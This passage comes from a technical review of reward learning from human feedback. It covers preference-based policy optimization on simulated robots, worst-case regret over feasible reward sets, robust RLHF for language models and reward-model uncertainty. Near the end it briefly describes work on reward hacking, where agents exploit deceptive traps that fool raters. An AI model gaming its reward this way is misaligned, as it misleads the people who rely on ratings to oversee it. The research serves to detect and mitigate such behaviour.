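Larger batches help too. If an error-free rater compared the average of four runs from each version and split ties evenly, the better version would win 57 per cent of the time. Zhang and Ying prove that ε shrinks at least roughly as fast as H/√D, but acknowledge that people may struggle to judge the average of a large batch.

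Rare disasters are a more worrying case. Suppose a new version does 1 point better than the old one on nine runs out of ten and 20 points worse on the tenth. An error-free rater who compares single runs votes for the new version 90 per cent of the time, although it is 1.1 points worse on average.

### Tests on simulated robots

Zhang and Ying trained two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, for 1,000 rounds. In each round, 101 simulated raters judged one pair of trajectories, which comes to 101,000 labels per run. The raters followed either a logistic or a linear link function. Three of the rival methods assumed that it was logistic:

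- ZPG, an earlier method by the same researchers, perturbs the system in the same way but converts the share of votes into an estimated gap in return, and takes larger steps for larger gaps.
- Online DPO is a version of direct preference optimization that collects new comparisons during training.
- The third method fits a reward model and then trains the robot on it.

The evolution strategy simply keeps whichever version the raters prefer, so it assumes no link function. The table gives the average return after training.

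| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Reward model | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |

Sign-SZPO lost about 50 points when the link function changed, while ZPG lost 388 on HalfCheetah and 248 on Hopper. ZPG still did well because the wrong formula gets the size of the gap wrong but its direction right, so only the length of each step is wrong. The evolution strategy also lost more than 400 points on Hopper, which a wrong assumption about the link can't explain. The linear raters' labels may have been less informative there, which could also account for some of ZPG's loss.

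Training on the reward model left the robot performing worse than when it started. This is weak evidence about reward models in general, because this one was a small network that learned only from the robot's initial behaviour.

Both kinds of rater satisfied the theorem's main assumption over most of the range of returns, so the experiments did not test a rater with a habit. The robots' movements were mostly deterministic, so chance had little effect. Zhang and Ying also used a small grid where moves often did not go as intended, with 1,000 trajectories between updates. Sign-SZPO and ZPG reached similar returns there when the link was linear, though ZPG took longer.

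Sign-SZPO produces a trained system but no reward function that the developer could reuse. If the task changes, the developer must collect new feedback from the raters.

### Keeping every compatible reward function

Lazzati and Metelli treat each piece of feedback as a constraint on the true reward function. If a rater prefers trajectory Y to trajectory X, this rules out every reward function that gives X a higher return than Y. If the rater follows the Bradley-Terry model and picks X over Y with a known frequency, this rules out every reward function that predicts a different frequency. The feasible set, R, contains the reward functions that satisfy every constraint.

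Most methods choose one member of this set, more or less arbitrarily, and act as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli instead write L(r, x) for the loss from choosing x when the true reward function is r, and choose the x that minimises

max L(r, x), taken over all r in R.

They call the smallest achievable value the "uninformativeness" of the feedback for the task.

Suppose a system has three actions and the learner doesn't know whether the rater labels honestly or in reverse. The labels suggest A is good and B is bad. The loss is regret.

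| Action | Payoff if honest | Payoff if reversed | Regret if honest | Regret if reversed | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B | −1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The method chooses C without determining whether the rater was honest. This choice halves the worst-case regret and so reaches the half-maximal bound that Everitt and colleagues proved. One trustworthy test question would show whether the rater was honest and reduce the worst-case regret to zero.

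This works only if the learner chooses an action rather than a compromise reward function. The midpoint of the two candidate reward functions would give all three actions a value of 0, so a system that maximised it would not favour C over A or B. The midpoint is also outside the feasible set, and Lazzati and Metelli show that this can happen in general.

Measuring the loss also improves on the sufficiency test of Skalse and colleagues, which feedback passes only if all candidates lead to the same choice. Suppose one candidate values three answers at 1, 0 and 0, and another values them at 0.9, 1 and 0. The candidates disagree about the best answer, so the feedback fails the test, yet giving the first answer never loses more than 0.1 points. The best mixture gives the first answer 91 per cent of the time and the second otherwise, and loses at most about 0.09 points on average. Lazzati and Metelli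 mistakenly suggest that giving the first two answers equally often would be better than always giving the first, but that would lose 0.5 points on average if the first candidate were true.

### An algorithm for worst-case estimates

Finding the worst candidate can be difficult. Lazzati and Metelli provide an algorithm, Rob-ReL, for one task, which is estimating how much more return one way of behaving earns than another. Over the feasible set, this difference ranges from a minimum of m to a maximum of M. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is the midpoint, (M + m)/2, which is wrong by at most (M − m)/2.

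To find m, the algorithm starts with an arbitrary reward function and repeatedly adjusts it to make the difference smaller. It attaches a penalty to each piece of feedback and raises the penalty while the current reward function violates that feedback. It finds M the same way, except that it adjusts the reward function to make the difference larger.

With high probability, the algorithm's estimate is off by at most the uninformativeness plus a chosen tolerance. The reported uninformativeness is also within that tolerance of its true value. The data and computation needed grow polynomially with the size of the problem, and halving the tolerance requires about four times as many sample trajectories.

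In a small simulation, an agent called Alice valued a ball, a square and a triangle on a road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The learner had to estimate from six pieces of feedback how much she preferred always steering right to always steering left. The true difference was 0.39, but the feedback was compatible with differences from −0.62 to 1.02, so it did not establish which of the two she preferred. The algorithm answered 0.2, the midpoint of that range, which limited its possible error to 0.82. A learner that picked an arbitrary value from the range could have been wrong by as much as 1.64.

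The guarantee requires the true reward function to be in the feasible set, and Rob-ReL's constraints assume that raters never make a mistake when comparing. A single wrong label can therefore remove the true reward function from the set. If a rater sometimes picks A over B and sometimes B over A, only reward functions that assign A and B equal value remain. The theorem then no longer applies, because it needs a reward function that satisfies all the feedback with some margin. A developer could instead use the majority of repeated labels as the constraint, but this brings back the assumption that raters are right more than half the time.

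### The price of caution

In the example of A, B and C, suppose the rater is 99 per cent likely to be honest. Choosing A would earn 0.98 points on average. The worst-case rule chooses C, which earns nothing, so it gives up nearly all of the possible gain. A has the higher average whenever the rater is more likely than not to be honest. Lazzati and Metelli use the worst case because they assume no probabilities over reward functions, and a developer who supplies such probabilities is making an assumption about raters.

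The other danger is that the feasible set leaves out the rater's actual labelling policy. If the learner considers only honest raters, it chooses A and calculates a worst-case regret of zero, but the actual regret would be 2 if the rater's labels were reversed.

Intermediate assumptions can be useful. Suppose the rater picks A over B 80 per cent of the time, and producing A uses 1 more point than producing B. The learner must decide whether A is worth the extra point. It is given that β lies between 0.5 and 2, and it may allow for a habit that adds to the log-odds for A.

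| Largest habit allowed | Possible advantage of A, before cost | Worst regret from A | Worst regret from B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 to 2.77 | 0.31 | 1.77 | A |
| 1 | 0.19 to 2.77 | 0.81 | 1.77 | A |
| 3 | −3.23 to 2.77 | 4.23 | 1.77 | B |

The learner can choose well without knowing β or the rater's habit exactly, but it needs a limit on how strong the habit can be. The 80 per cent figure is the same in every row, so the limit has to come from other evidence, such as an experiment with answers of equal length.

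### Robust training of language models

A cautious learner gives up less if it limits regret instead of maximizing its worst payoff. Suppose A's payoff is 10 when the rater is honest and the other payoffs are unchanged. C still has the best worst payoff, 0 against −1. But a learner that chooses C could now miss out on 10 points, while one that chooses A could miss out on only 2, so a learner that limits regret and must pick a single action picks A.

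*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) applies this idea to language models. It starts from a learned reward model and considers every set of scores within a total distance δ of the learned scores for each prompt. If the learned scores for three answers are 2, 1.5 and 0 and δ is 1, always giving the first answer risks a regret of 0.5, because the second might really be worth 2.5. Giving the first answer 75 per cent of the time and the second 25 per cent reduces the worst regret to 0.375. A learner that maximised the worst payoff would give each of the first two answers half the time, even though the first scored higher.

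The researchers compared the methods by their peak score on a separate "gold" reward model, which stood in for people's real preferences. Limiting regret scored 1.43, while two standard training algorithms, GRPO and PPO, scored 1.27 and 1.20 respectively. Maximising the worst payoff scored only 0.79, so this form of caution did worse than the standard algorithms did without any.

The choice of δ is an assumption about the raters, because the true average preference of users must lie within δ of the learned scores. If the raters in the example reversed their labels, δ would have to be at least 4 to include their real values, even after allowing for a harmless constant shift in the scores. Wang and colleagues increase δ as the language model drifts from its original behaviour, since a reward model is less reliable on unfamiliar text. But a habit that all the raters share distorts the scores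 even before the model drifts.

Other methods measure uncertainty by disagreement. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, consider several reward models that score the same answer. Developers may use the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for variance. All three are limits or approximations of one formula,

−τ ln(average of exp(−r/τ)),

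where r is a model's score and τ sets the degree of caution. A very large τ gives the average and a very small one gives the lowest score. If eight models score an answer at 2 and two score it at −2, the average is 1.2, the lowest score is −2, and the formula with τ = 1 gives −0.46.

Hahami and colleagues stress that the result is only as informative as the uncertainty estimate behind it, and a single Bradley-Terry reward model provides no such estimate. Training several models on the same labels may not capture the relevant uncertainty either. If the raters all favoured long answers, every model would score a long answer highly, the variance between their scores would be small, and all three rules would leave the score almost unchanged.

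*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses disagreement among the raters themselves. It simulates three raters: one gives stable and accurate scores, one consistently but mildly favours deceptive traps, and one scores the traps erratically. The agent discounts rewards where the raters' scores differ. This method detects only traps that fool some raters more than others.

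In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026), the developer trains a system on the current reward model, shows people what it does and uses their feedback to find the reward model's errors. This can expose behaviour that scores highly but that people dislike when they see it. However, the method treats the feedback as a sample of the gap between the learned and true rewards, so a rater's habit that affected the first labels could also affect the corrections.

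A developer could use several reward models that make different assumptions about raters. One model could treat a preference for long answers as something people value, while another could treat it as a rating habit and subtract its effect. The models would then score long answers differently even if they learned from the same labels, and a cautious rule could act on that difference. This approach would still only cover habits the developer had already thought of.
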